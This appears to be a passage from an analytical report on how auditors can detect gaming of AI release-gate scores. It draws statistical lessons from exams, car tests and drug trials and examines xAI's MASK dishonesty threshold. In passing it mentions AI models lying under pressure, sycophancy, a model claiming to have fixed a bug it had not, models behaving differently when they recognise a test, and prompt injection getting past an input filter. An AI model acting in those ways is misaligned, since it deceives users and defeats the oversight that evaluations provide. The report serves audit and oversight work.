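If developers report the latest score instead of the better one, all the first scores just below *c* disappear. Only the second scores of models that failed the first test remain there, with a density of 0.5. The density just above *c* stays at 1.5, so the jump is larger.

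A developer might instead run every model twice, whatever the first result, and report the better score. Each run then has a half chance of being the one reported, whichever side of *c* its score falls on. The density is therefore 1 on both sides, with no jump, even though the reported scores are on average 0.56σ, or 0.9 points, too high.

Away from the threshold, the effects of a rerun fade as follows.

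| Reporting rule | 3.2 points short | 1.6 short | Just short | Just past | 1.6 past | 3.2 past |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun after a fail, report the better | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.24 | 1.08 |
| Rerun after a fail, report the latest | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.24 | 1.08 |
| Always run twice, report the better | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In both cases with a jump, developers made a precise decision without precisely controlling the score. Reruns add 0.5 to the density on each side of the threshold, so the imbalance comes entirely from the first scores, which have a density of 1 on the pass side and either 0.5 or 0 on the fail side.

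The same models pass under all three rules, because a model passes if at least one of its two runs does. With 20 models per point, a gate that allows one run wrongly passes about 13 models whose true scores fall short and wrongly fails about 13 whose true scores are good enough. With two runs, it wrongly passes 22 and wrongly fails 4. A density test could detect the second runs if developers rerun only after a fail, but not if they always run twice.

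When developers always run the test twice, reported scores just past *c* are also about 0.9 points higher than the models' true scores, on average. If developers rerun only after a fail, the difference is about 0.3 points, because two-thirds of these models passed on the first run and those first-run scores are right on average.

More reruns make the jump larger. Suppose developers do up to *k* runs, stop at the first pass, and report the best score if none passes. A score at *c* on run *j* counts only if all the earlier runs failed, so it must be the highest of *j* scores. The chance of this is 1/*j*, so the density on the pass side is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*k*, while the density on the fail side stays at 1. The pass-side density is 2.28 with five runs and 2.93 with ten, so with ten runs about three-quarters of the scores right beside the threshold are passes. A developer that always does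 ten runs and reports the best inflates its score by 2.5 points on average but leaves no jump.

### Threshold and minimum strategies

Academic researchers face similar choices when they p-hack, meaning they adjust an analysis until its p-value is low enough to count as significant. *The Power of Tests for Detecting p-Hacking* (Elliott, Kudrin and Wüthrich, 2024) compares two ways of doing this. With the threshold strategy, a researcher runs the preferred analysis and stops if the p-value is at most 0.05. Otherwise the researcher tries other analyses and, if none reaches 0.05, reports the smallest p-value. With the minimum strategy, the researcher runs every analysis and always reports the smallest p-value. The threshold strategy corresponds to rerunning a model only after it fails, and the minimum strategy to always running it several times.

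Their formula for choosing between two independent datasets gives the same result as the two-run example. Let *F* be the chance that a single analysis fails to reach significance. The threshold strategy multiplies the honest density by 1 + *F* just on the pass side of the cutoff and by 2*F* just on the fail side. With *F* = ½, these factors are 1.5 and 1. The minimum strategy multiplies both sides by 2*F*, so it leaves no jump at the cutoff.

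The formula applies to a group of studies with the same true effect or, at a release gate, to a group of models with the same true score. Under the formula, the size of the jump depends on that true score.

| Chance that one run fails | Density just short | Density just past | Share of passes beside *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2 | 1.1 | 85% |
| 50% | 1 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 90% | 1.8 | 1.9 | 51% |

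Rerunning is easiest to detect among models that would usually pass anyway and almost undetectable among those that should fail, which is unhelpful for a safety audit. A weak model usually fails its second run too, and reporting the better score moves many results up to just below *c* as well as past it.

Elliott and colleagues measured how often several tests detect p-hacking when it is present. They simulated samples of 5,000 p-values from studies with no true effects, with half the researchers p-hacking, and applied the tests to the p-values up to 0.15. A density test detected the threshold strategy in 15% to 26% of samples, depending on what the researchers were adjusting. It detected the minimum strategy in 4% to 5%, which is about its false alarm rate. Most analyses fail when there are no true effects, so these simulations resemble the bottom row of the table, and a density test would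 do better with stronger studies. It would still not detect the minimum strategy, because that strategy leaves no jump at the cutoff.

A test that combined several restrictions on the shape of the distribution did better. It detected the threshold strategy in 22% to 95% of samples and the minimum strategy in 4% to 14%. It relies partly on ceilings derived by Elliott, Kudrin and Wüthrich (2021), in *Detecting p-hacking*. If researchers run *M* independent analyses and report the smallest p-value, the density of reported p-values is

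*M* · (1 − *G*(*p*))^(*M*−1) · *g*(*p*)

where *g* is the density of honest p-values and *G*(*p*) is the share of them at or below *p*. This curve has no jump or hump if *g* has none, but it can rise above the highest density that sampling error allows for honest results.

A similar ceiling exists for benchmark scores. If developers honestly report single runs with independent errors of 1.6 points, at most about 25% of all scores can fall in any one-point interval, even if every model has the same true score. If developers always reported the best of ten runs, about 42% of scores could fall in one interval when the models have the same true score, and an auditor could detect this. But real models differ in quality, so their scores would usually be too spread out to reach the ceiling.

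### How many scores an auditor needs

Let *s* be the share of scores on the pass side of a caliper test's two bands when developers are gaming the gate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the imbalance with a one-sided test at the 5% level, the auditor needs about this many scores in the bands:

*N* = [ (1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(*s*(1 − *s*))) / (*s* − 0.5) ]²

A density test needs more. The last column of the next table uses McCrary's standard error formula and assumes that the imbalance is constant across the bandwidth.

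| What developers do | Fail:pass split | Caliper test | Density test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half rerun after a fail and report the better | 44:56 | 500 scores | 2,400 scores |
| All rerun after a fail and report the better | 40:60 | 150 scores | 750 scores |
| All rerun after a fail and report the latest | 25:75 | 23 scores | 130 scores |

The caliper test needs only about a fifth as many scores, but an auditor who can't assume that honest scores would split evenly has to collect the larger sample.

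Even the caliper figures understate how many scores an auditor needs, because they use the split between passes and failures right at the threshold. In bands one standard error wide, the share of passes falls from 60% to about 58%, and the auditor needs about 260 scores instead of 150. The 2025 announcements that Baack and colleagues examined covered only 139 models, and few of these could be close to any one threshold.

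A test that finds nothing in a small sample is weak evidence of honesty. With 20 scores in the bands, a significant result requires at least 15 passes. Even if every developer reran its failing models and reported the better score, the test would reach that number only about 13% of the time. A significant result from 20 scores would be more informative, provided that honest scores would have split evenly and that developers had published their failing scores.

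### Aiming past the threshold

A developer that knows its score will be noisy can also train the model until its true score is safely past *c*, and then run the test once. For a 95% chance of passing, the true score must be past *c* by 1.645 standard errors, which is 2.6 points when σ is 1.6 points. NetEase's advice to aim for a refusal rate of 97% where China's standard requires 95% follows the same logic.

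The best margin depends on the stakes. If passing is worth β and each point of improvement costs κ, the developer chooses the margin *m* that maximises

β · Φ(*m*/σ) − κ*m*

where Φ(*m*/σ) is the chance that a model with a true score *m* points past the threshold will pass. With β = 10 and κ = 2, the best margin is 1.1 points, which gives a 75% chance of passing. If β rises to 30, it is 2.6 points, and the chance is about 95%.

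With these higher stakes, improving a model is worthwhile whenever its true score is between 11.6 points below *c* and 2.6 points above it. If there were 20 models per point, about 284 would move to a true score 2.6 points above the threshold. After a single noisy run of each model, the histogram would have about 1 score per point at two points below *c*, 20 at *c*, and 80 at 2.6 points above it. It would rise steeply to a smooth hump, with no jump. A caliper test would report a severe imbalance, while a density test with enough data and a narrow bandwidth would correctly find the distribution continuous.

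The auditor could not tell from either result whether the developers had reached their target by making the models lie less or by training them on the test questions, because both methods would produce the same histogram. Distinguishing between them would require a held-out test.

In Ishihara and Sawada's terms, these developers have no precise control, because noise determines the final result. They also make no precise decision, because they improve models on both sides of *c* before the official test. An economist would therefore count the manipulation as harmless, even if every model had passed by memorising the answers.

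### Failing scores that nobody publishes

Conversely, the density of published scores can jump at the threshold *c* without any gaming. Suppose developers test each model once, accept the result, shelve the models that fail, and publish scores only for those they release. The published histogram then has a density of 1 just past *c* and 0 just short of it. With enough scores, a caliper or density test will reject its null hypothesis, even though the developers did what the gate requires.

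Developers can cause a false alarm by withholding only some of their failing scores. If they withhold one in three, the published scores near the threshold split 60:40 between passing and failing, the same as if every developer had rerun its failing models and reported the better result.

Elliott and colleagues simulated the equivalent in academic publishing, with journals that published every significant result but only a tenth of the others. The density test's detection rate for the minimum strategy rose from 4–5% to 91–97%. The strategy itself leaves no jump at the cutoff, so the increase must come from the missing results. When the chance of publication instead fell smoothly as the p-value rose, the rate stayed at 4–5%. They note that p-hacking generally can't be distinguished from this kind of selective publication without further assumptions.

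Schools in Romania may provide a real example. A computer system at the education ministry assigns pupils to secondary schools by score ranking, so it seems impossible to adjust a score to reach a better school. However, when Ishihara and Sawada reanalysed a study of how these pupils did in their final exams, they found that in towns with only two schools, the density of pupils in the data was 31% lower just below the cutoff for the better school than just above it. Their explanation is that pupils who missed the better school were less likely to take the final exam, and so dropped out of the data. Among selective schools, where nearly everyone takes the exam, the difference was only about 1%.

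The shape of the gap below the threshold may help an auditor distinguish withheld scores from reruns. If developers rerun a failed test and report the latest score, the gap mostly closes within two standard errors of the threshold. If they withhold a third of failing scores at random, the density stays a third too low at every distance below the threshold. But the auditor would need many failing scores and a good estimate of how many there should have been. Developers might also be more willing to publish a narrow fail than a bad one, which would make the gap grow with distance from the threshold. Or they might withhold only the scores of models that nearly passed while they worked on those models, which would produce a gap like the one from reruns. A complete record of every test run would be much better evidence.

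### The traces of each strategy

The densities below assume independent noise, a single fixed threshold and true scores that would be evenly spread near *c* if developers ignored the gate. The last column refers to the average across all published scores.

| What developers do | Density just short of *c* | Density just past *c* | Visible trace | Scores inflated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run once and publish everything | 1 | 1 | none | no |
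| Move failing scores exactly to *c* | 0 | spike | spike and gap | yes |
| Rerun after a fail, report the better | 1 | 1.5 | jump | yes |
| Rerun after a fail, report the latest | 0.5 | 1.5 | larger jump, with a gap | yes |
| Always run twice, report the better | 1 | 1 | none | yes |
| Train on the test to a target past *c* | equal to the pass side | equal to the fail side | smooth hump past *c* | yes |
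| Train honestly to the same target | equal to the pass side | equal to the fail side | smooth hump past *c* | no |
| Run once and publish only passes | 0 | 1 | jump, with no failing scores | yes, because lucky passes remain and unlucky fails do not |

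## What bunching studies found in exams, car tests and drug trials

A distribution of AI scores often fits both gaming and an innocent explanation. Researchers who study exams, car tests and drug trials have faced the same problem with far more data. They found the most convincing evidence of manipulation when a reform removed the opportunity for it, or when they could compare the official score with a second measurement.

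### New York's Regents exams

High school students in New York State must pass Regents exams in five core subjects to graduate. The exams are scored from 0 to 100. At first a student could get the lowest diploma with 55 in each subject, but the state phased this out, and 65 became the pass mark for nearly everyone. For most of the period studied, teachers at the student's own school marked the exams. Until 2011, state rules required them to mark maths and science papers a second time if the score was between 60 and 64. The teachers could therefore control scores precisely and knew which students had narrowly failed.

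Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019), in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, showed that teachers used this control systematically. The main sample was 1,629,910 exams taken by 514,632 New York City students between the 2003–04 and 2009–10 school years. It included only first attempts, because students retaking an exam they failed can cause bunching without any help from teachers. The researchers used an excess-mass estimator to compare the missing scores below each pass mark with the extra ones at or just above it. They estimated that teachers had inflated the scores on 5.7% of all exams, and on 43.9% of those near a pass mark.

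Economists using this method usually have to guess how far people can move a score, but here they could work it out from the marking rules. In maths and science, a teacher could usually add just enough partial credit to reach exactly 65. In English, one more point on an essay typically added four to the final score, so a paper at 63 went to 67. The spikes fitted these rules, with nearly all the extra maths and science scores exactly at the pass marks and the extra English scores spread over several values.

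Dee and colleagues also ruled out several innocent explanations. Some final scores were common only because two raw scores converted to them. On one science exam in June 2004, for example, 1,820 students scored 77, about twice as many as scored 76 or 78. The researchers corrected for this by dividing such counts by the number of raw scores behind them. They also checked the city's maths and English tests for younger pupils, which had important cutoffs but which the state marked centrally. The distribution of those scores was smooth at the cutoffs.

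The distribution of scores was smooth below the re-marking range, which suggests that teachers were not simply correcting mistakes when they marked a paper again. Honest corrections would have lowered some scores and left extra ones below that range. The data are consistent with teachers correcting only the mistakes that had hurt a student, and stopping at the pass mark. Dee and colleagues count that as manipulation, and the same reasoning applies to a developer that looks for bugs only after a failed test.

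The strongest evidence came from two reforms. After newspapers reported the bunching in February 2011, the state banned re-marking and later ordered teachers to stop marking their own students' exams. About half of the city's high schools joined a trial of central marking in June 2012, and the rest followed by June 2013. The table gives the estimated share of scores near 65 that teachers inflated.

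| June exams | Schools in the 2012 trial | Other schools |
|---|---|---|
| 2010, before the reforms | 73.2% | 62.4% |
| 2011, re-marking banned | 17.2% | 13.0% |
| 2012, central marking in trial schools only | 0.4% | 12.3% |
| 2013, central marking everywhere | none detected | none detected |

In 2012 the spike disappeared from the schools with central marking but remained in the others. A bump in the honest distribution could in principle explain a spike, but not this difference between the schools. All the schools were already under the ban on re-marking, so the comparison doesn't show whether central marking would have removed the spike without the ban.

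Dee and colleagues conclude that teachers inflated scores mainly to spare students the consequences of barely failing. Money and official pressure don't seem to have been the motive. Schools that the city had graded D or F inflated 43.4% of the scores near a pass mark, and schools graded A or B inflated 42.1%. In an experiment that paid schools bonuses partly for exam results, eligible schools inflated slightly fewer scores than the others. Like those teachers, a developer's staff might raise a score because they believe the model deserves to pass, so an auditor shouldn't look only where the commercial stakes are highest.

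An inflated score raised a student's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points but lowered the chance of meeting the requirements for a more advanced diploma by about 10 points. Students who failed after the reforms often studied the material again, and some eventually scored well above 65.

### SAT retakes

Students can take the SAT, an American college entrance exam, several times. They can't adjust their scores precisely, because the exam's owner marks it centrally and students don't know how raw points will convert to the final scale. Their only option is to retake the exam after seeing their exact first score.

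Goodman, Gurantz and Smith (2019), in *Take Two! SAT Retaking and College Enrollment Gaps*, studied 12 million students due to finish high school between 2006 and 2014. Total SAT scores then ran from 600 to 2400 in steps of 10. Students whose first score was just below a multiple of 100 were on average 0.9 percentage points more likely to retake the exam than students at or just above it. The difference was about 12 percentage points at the highest of these thresholds. Round numbers have no special consequence in the exam itself, but students may aim for one or expect colleges to care about it.

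The distribution of first scores was smooth at the round numbers, and students on either side had similar incomes and family backgrounds. When the SAT had two sections and a maximum score of 1600, the retake rate jumped at round numbers on that scale. Those jumps largely disappeared after the exam gained a third section, as we would expect if students were reacting to the total score they saw.

Pope and Simonsohn had already inferred in 2011 that students just below round numbers retake more often. They had no direct record of retakes, so they relied on lumps in the distribution of students' best scores. This method works where the effect is large, but the average effect would be very hard to detect. If 60% of retakers beat their first total, an extra 0.9% of students retaking would lower the density of best scores just below a round number by only about 0.5%. A caliper test would need roughly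 840,000 scores near the threshold to have an 80% chance of detecting this, and a density test would need about four million. With a record of first scores and retakes, comparing retake rates would need about 73,000 students.

Retaking the exam raised scores partly through better performance and partly through selection. Students who retook it because of a near miss scored 46 points more in total on their second attempt. Their "superscore", which many colleges use and which combines the best result on each section from any attempt, rose by 88 points. The extra 42 points came entirely from ignoring sections on which students did worse the second time.

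Even the 46 points may include some luck. Students in the lower half of the range gained 91 points, while those in the upper half gained only 22. Some low first scores may have been unlucky and would tend to rise on a second attempt anyway, but high scorers also have less room to improve. Goodman and colleagues attribute the gain to learning or familiarity with the test. Familiarity is of doubtful value to a college, since it may help a student with little besides the SAT.

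### European car tests

Car makers can modify a vehicle before it is tested. The European Union's official fuel test ran a car on rollers through a fixed series of speeds, in facilities that the makers funded. The rules didn't expressly forbid modified test cars. *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2019) describes makers removing side mirrors and optional equipment, taping over seams and over-inflating tyres. Makers could also tune the engine for the speeds in the test.

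To see how much fuel the cars used on the road, Reynaert and Sallee obtained records from a Dutch fuel-card company whose customers enter their odometer reading when they buy fuel. The final sample had 24 million purchases by 266,000 drivers of more than 2,500 types of car. The researchers divided the litres bought by the distance driven since the last purchase, then calculated

performance gap = (road consumption − official consumption) / official consumption

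The gap between official and road fuel consumption was about 12% for the oldest cars in the sample, released by 1998, and almost 55% for cars released in 2014. Official consumption fell from 6.2 litres per 100 km for 2006 models to under 4 for 2014 models, while road consumption fell only from 6.5 to 5.9 between the 2008 and 2014 models. The European Union announced limits on carbon emissions, which depend directly on fuel use, in 2007 and began enforcing them in 2012. Reynaert and Sallee estimate that about 65% of the improvement in official ratings after the policy began was false.

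The growth of the gap is better evidence of gaming than the original 12%, which could reflect the difference between real roads and a laboratory. The researchers could measure this growth because the test had been in use for roughly a decade before the limits. They also saw cars of different ages on the road in the same month, so they could separate the effect of a car's release year from changes in traffic, weather and fuel prices. Diesel cars, which were about 30% more efficient than petrol cars, didn't show a larger or faster-growing gap, which is evidence against the explanation that drivers of efficient cars became careless about fuel. The gap rose sharply under every set of controls, ending between about 30% and 50%.

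The data have two weaknesses. Most of the drivers had company cars and didn't pay for their own fuel, so their driving may have been unusual. If their habits stayed the same, this affects the estimate of the gap's size more than the estimate of its change. The policy also affected all the makers at about the same time, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. The evidence linking the policy to the gap therefore rests mostly on timing, although the gap grew at all ten of the brands with the most data.

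A density test of individual cars' ratings would have been little use here, because the European limit applied to the average of all the cars a maker sold and no single car had to meet it. Makers improved their ratings across the range, which shifted the whole distribution, as happens when every AI developer trains on the test questions.

The Volkswagen scandal was a more extreme case. The company's diesel cars had software that recognised a laboratory test and reduced nitrogen oxide emissions while it lasted, so repeating the test in another laboratory could have given the same clean result. Similarly, if an AI model behaves differently when it recognises a test, fresh questions in the usual format might not reveal this.

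### Drug trials

The usual threshold in a drug trial is a p-value of 5%, which corresponds to a test statistic of 1.96. Phase II trials test a drug on a fairly small group of patients, and phase III trials test it on a larger one. American regulators rely mainly on phase III when deciding whether a company may sell the drug.

Adda, Decker and Ottaviani (2020), in *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results across phases*, examined 12,621 p-values from 4,977 trials in ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry. They found no spike just above a z-score of 1.96, the 5% significance threshold, but a density test showed a jump there in phase III trials by companies outside the ten largest. They read this as a sign that some companies had concealed nonsignificant results. They found no meaningful jump for secondary outcomes, which matter less for approval.

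Adda and colleagues excluded Colgate-Palmolive's trials because the company's way of reporting p-values would have created a large, misleading spike right at the threshold. It had reported a p-value of exactly 0.05 for 137 of its 150 results, apparently meaning "0.05 or less".

In company-sponsored trials, 45.7% of phase II results were significant, compared with 70.6% in phase III. This increase also looked suspicious, but companies tend to drop a drug after a poor phase II trial, so the drugs that reach phase III should be better than average. To estimate how much this explained, the researchers read the phase II protocols and looked for later phase III trials of the same drug for the same condition. They estimated how the chance of continuing depended on the phase II result, then gave more weight to the results that made continuing more likely. This gave the share of phase III results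 that would be expected to be significant from selective continuation alone.

| Sponsor | Rise from phase II to phase III | Explained by continuation | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten largest companies | 21.9 points | 18.5 points | 3.4 points |
| Smaller companies | 25.8 points | 7.4 points | 18.4 points |

The unexplained part was statistically significant for the smaller companies but not for the largest. Even for the smaller companies, it isn't a direct measure of manipulation, because the calculation assumes that a phase III trial would on average get the same test statistic as a similar phase II trial. A drug that works should get a stronger result in phase III because the trial is larger. But some drugs continue because they were lucky in phase II, and their results should get worse. These two errors have opposite effects, and it's hard to know which is larger.

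An AI developer that tests early versions of a model and finishes only the promising ones would also end up with few failing scores. An auditor who didn't have the early results could mistake this for gaming.

Decker and Ottaviani (2023), in *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials*, later used the same registry to test whether committing to a plan in advance makes a difference. They compared trials registered by the start date with trials registered later. In the late group, the density of results was 54% higher just past the threshold than just short of it, while the early group showed no such jump. Careful researchers may be more likely to register early, but the difference remained in caliper tests that controlled for the sponsor and other features of the trial's design. Decker and Ottaviani acknowledge that this doesn't prove that registration was the cause. Much of the data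 is also missing, since only 9.5% of the eligible trials had reported an exact p-value.

In *The Unfolding SPIRIT of Science*, Guzman, Jelveh and Kogut studied a 2013 checklist of what researchers should write in a trial's plan before it starts. They found signs of p-hacking in academic trials, but fewer in those that began after the checklist appeared. In a separate set of more than 300,000 medical publications, only those that relied on clinical trials improved, which makes a general improvement in medical research a less likely explanation.

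Adda and colleagues found a jump for smaller companies and none for non-industry sponsors, but Guzman and colleagues later found little sign of p-hacking in company trials. Their samples differed, since the later study included tests of medical devices and behavioural treatments, combined large and small companies, and kept only p-values with at least three digits. Even so, two careful studies of one registry differed on which group's results looked suspicious, so an auditor should be reluctant to accuse a group based only on the shape of a distribution.

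### Where the comparison with AI is weak

AI auditors may have only a handful of models near any one threshold, compared with over a million exams in New York City. But a change in the overall success rate can show up in a smaller sample. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of treatments for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 showed a significant benefit, and null results became more common afterwards. However, AI models improve so quickly that their pass rates would probably change from year to year even without reform.

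AI tests also change too often for a simple comparison over time. The European fuel test was used before and after the emissions limits, which gave researchers a baseline. A benchmark such as SWE-bench Verified may not stay in use long enough to provide one. If a developer adopts a new benchmark at the same time as a stricter testing procedure, either change could explain a drop in its scores.

Teachers in New York couldn't change the pass mark, and car makers couldn't rewrite the European limits, but most Western AI companies can revise their own thresholds. These companies also decide who runs the test. New York State could take marking away from schools, but no outside authority can take testing away from a company whose gate is voluntary. China's gate is closer to the New York case because it has fixed national pass rates and hundreds of providers, but the public can't see the providers'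 scores.

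## A worked case: xAI's honesty threshold, 2025 to 2026

Elon Musk's AI company xAI is unusual among Western developers because it published both a numerical release gate and the scores of models that failed it. Its Risk Management Framework, issued in August 2025, made a dishonesty rate below 50% on the MASK benchmark a criterion for deploying a model (xAI, 2025). This is a standard gate with the threshold *c* at 50% and passing scores below it. Of the six MASK scores xAI published that year, four were between 43% and 49%, which looks like the bunching that the payoff model predicts. The other two were 63% and 71.9%, and xAI released those versions anyway.

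### How MASK measures lying

MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) is designed to separate lying from ordinary error. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes the procedure. For each of 1,000 questions, the tester puts the model in a situation where lying would be advantageous and records its answer. The tester then finds out, in a separate conversation, what the model believes about the same fact, and checks whether the answer contradicts that belief.

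Suppose a model playing a sales assistant tells a customer that a phone is waterproof. The model has lied if it says in neutral conversations that the phone isn't waterproof, but it has only made a mistake if it calls the phone waterproof there too.

The dishonesty rate is the share of all 1,000 questions on which the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it. Questions that the model dodges, or on which its beliefs change each time the tester asks, don't count as lies but stay in the total. A rate of 49% therefore understates how often the model lies when it has a consistent belief and answers the question. If a model dodged 200 questions and had no consistent belief on another 200, 490 lies would be 82% of the remaining 600. A developer could also lower the rate by making its model more evasive, without making it tell the truth more often. xAI's cards give only the overall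 rate, so outsiders can't tell how much evasion contributed to it.

### The origin of the 50% figure

A company that writes its own threshold could choose one that its model already passes. xAI first suggested 50% in a draft framework of 10 February 2025, five months before it launched Grok 4. That draft and a second one ten days later both gave the limit as "X%", with 50% as an example. They applied only to future models "not currently in development". This excluded Grok 4, which xAI later disclosed it had begun training around September 2024.

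xAI published the final version on 20 August 2025, the same day as the Grok 4 card, which reported a score of 43%. So xAI presumably knew that Grok 4 passed when it turned the example into a rule, but it hadn't invented the threshold to fit that score.

xAI's choice of which thresholds to keep is more suspicious. The drafts also suggested limits for six tests of dangerous knowledge and skill, and xAI dropped all six. The table compares those limits with the scores xAI later published for Grok 4.

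| Test | Example limit, February 2025 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (laboratory troubleshooting) | 15% | 60% |
| WMDP-Bio (hazardous biology) | 65% | 87% |
| ProtocolQA (repairing laboratory protocols) | 50% | 76% |
| BioLP-bench (finding errors in protocols) | 20% | 47% |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 30% | 43% |
| WMDP-Cyber (hazardous cybersecurity) | 50% | 79% |
| MASK (lying under pressure) | below 50% | 43% |

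Of these seven limits, xAI kept the only one that Grok 4's published score met. If xAI kept it for that reason, this was a kind of best-of-*k* selection on thresholds instead of scores.

There is a more innocent explanation. xAI measured Grok 4's dangerous capabilities with its safeguards removed, whereas the drafts used the limits to decide whether safeguards were adequate. A model that refuses most virology questions would score far lower than 60%. The drafts noted that the best models of January 2025 already scored 35.4% on the virology test, more than twice the suggested limit, and that OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 82.2% on WMDP-Bio. xAI almost certainly didn't expect a leading model to stay below those limits without safeguards, so the table can't show that Grok 4 would have failed.

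The drafts also had four example limits on a model's values, such as how strongly it favoured gaining power, and xAI dropped those too. The August framework added one threshold, requiring models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry. It promised more thresholds, but the December version repeated that promise without adding any.

The wording also became looser. The February version called safeguards "adequate only if" the model's scores were within the limits. The August framework dropped that sentence and said that xAI would balance various factors when deciding whether to deploy a model. It kept a clause from the drafts under which the expected benefits of a release might outweigh the risks identified by one benchmark. That clause makes the threshold partly advisory, even though the 50% criterion is worded like a mechanical rule.

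### The scores of 2025

The scores come from the Grok 4 card and xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) and *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025). The *z* column gives each score's distance from 50% in standard errors, with positive values for passing scores.

| Model | Date of card | Dishonesty rate | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 20 August | 43% | +4.4 |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 26 August | 71.9% | −13.9 |
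| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | 19 September | 47% | +1.9 |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 19 September | 63% | −8.2 |
| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | 17 November | 49% | +0.6 |
| Grok 4.1, without reasoning | 17 November | 46% | +2.5 |

Grok 4's score could not have affected its launch. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, described the model as already public on 17 July, a month before xAI adopted the rule.

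The card for Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model, came six days after the rule, and the model's score exceeded the threshold by almost 22 points. xAI suggested that its safety training was partly responsible, because it had taught the model to answer every question that didn't show clear intent to do something prohibited. xAI's reasons for not being worried were that the model was weaker than Grok 4 on every dangerous capability it tested, and that it didn't expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. But the card also acknowledges that people can use it as a general chat model, which was xAI's reason for running most of the usual safety tests on it. A programming model can also mislead its users, for example by claiming to have fixed a bug that it hasn't fixed.

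xAI didn't explain why it released the non-reasoning mode of Grok 4 Fast, which scored 63%. It noted that turning off reasoning made the model noticeably more dishonest, and it advised developers of applications where truthfulness matters to keep reasoning on and add an instruction to be honest. The framework doesn't specify whether each mode of a model has to pass, but the average of the two modes, 55%, would also have failed.

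None of the four cards compares its score with the 50% threshold. xAI didn't cite the clause on expected benefits either, so readers can't tell whether it had decided on an exception or disregarded the rule. It might have argued that the clause covered a specialised coding model, since the clause refers to "a particular modality and/or type of release".

### How easily xAI could move the score

xAI tested what would happen if it added a few sentences to Grok 4 Fast's system prompt, telling the model to answer factual questions truthfully and to remind users briefly of the truth when they ask for something incorrect.

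| Grok 4 Fast | Without the instruction | With the instruction | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With reasoning | 47% | 21% | −26 points |
| Without reasoning | 63% | 54% | −9 points |

The standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 2 points, so chance can't explain either change. An easily written instruction changed the score by up to 26 points, much more than the gap between most of these models' scores and the threshold.

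According to xAI, the prompt it deployed with Grok 4 Fast had no honesty instruction. Elsewhere in the card, xAI writes that it did use one to reduce deception in this model. That passage is nearly identical to one in the Grok 4 card, so xAI probably copied it by mistake. The first statement is easier to believe because it is more specific and comes with separate scores for the prompt with and without the instruction.

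Grok 4 did have an honesty instruction. xAI wrote that it sharply reduced deception but published no score without it. If it had the same effect as on Grok 4 Fast, between 9 and 26 points, Grok 4 would have scored between 52% and 69% without it and failed. That is a guess, because the two models may respond differently. If the instruction was part of the product, xAI was entitled to include it in the test. Still, Grok 4 may have passed because of its prompt, and the framework didn't specify which prompt to use.

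Settings can also distort results by accident. In the Grok 4.1 card, xAI disclosed that it had tested earlier models' refusals of harmful requests only in English, although its test set covered six languages. Grok 4.1 answered 5% to 7% of the requests on the full set, whereas Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast had answered about 0% on the English-only test. Some of the difference may come from the models themselves.

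The limit for restricted biology and chemistry questions was just as loosely specified. xAI's framework set a maximum answer rate of 1 in 20 but didn't specify whether it applied to attacks. Grok 4.1's input filter, which blocks dangerous requests before they reach the model, missed 3% of restricted biology requests, but 20% when xAI added a prompt injection, meaning text meant to trick the system. The first figure is below the limit and the second is far above it, though neither is the final answer rate, because the model might still refuse requests the filter misses.

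Sampling error matters much less than these choices, except for Grok 4.1 with reasoning, whose score of 49% is only 0.6 standard errors below the threshold. A model with a true rate of 50% would score 49% or lower on about 27% of new 1,000-question tests, and a model with a true rate of 49% would fail about as often. A rule requiring the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval to be below 50% would have rejected Grok 4.1's score and narrowly accepted Grok 4 Fast's 47%.

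### The caliper test on xAI's scores

Four of the six scores are within 10 points of the threshold, and all four are on the pass side. The one-sided *p*-value is (1/2)⁴, or 0.0625. That is the lowest value this test can give with four scores, so the result could not have been significant at the 5% level.

The 10-point width is also the one that makes xAI look worst, and it is easy to choose after seeing the scores.

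| Distance from 50% | Scores included | Passes | One-sided *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 5 points | 3 | 3 | 0.13 |
| 10 points | 4 | 4 | 0.06 |
| 15 points | 5 | 4 | 0.19 |
| 25 points | 6 | 4 | 0.34 |

Even 0.0625 overstates the evidence, because the scores are related. Two come from modes of Grok 4.1, which xAI describes as an update to Grok 4. Counting Grok 4.1 once leaves three passes out of three and a *p*-value of 0.125. If we also leave out Grok 4, which xAI launched before the rule existed, two passes remain and the *p*-value is 0.25.

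The fair-coin assumption is also doubtful, because one company's models might all naturally score in the mid-40s. Scores from before the threshold existed would help check this, but xAI published no model cards before Grok 4's. A larger sample was also unlikely, because xAI changed the test after publishing four scores near the threshold.

### Four explanations

Grok 4.1 is the best candidate for deliberate tuning to the threshold. xAI trained it to be honest, reported that this reduced its lying, and ended up with a dishonesty rate one point below the 50% limit. A developer that trained until the model passed and then stopped would get a similar result. But Grok 4.1 with reasoning was more dishonest than Grok 4, and its rate of sycophancy (giving in to a user's wrong suggestion), for which xAI had no threshold, rose from 7% to 19%. Since both rates rose, xAI may have just made a more agreeable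 model whose dishonesty rate happened to stay below 50%.

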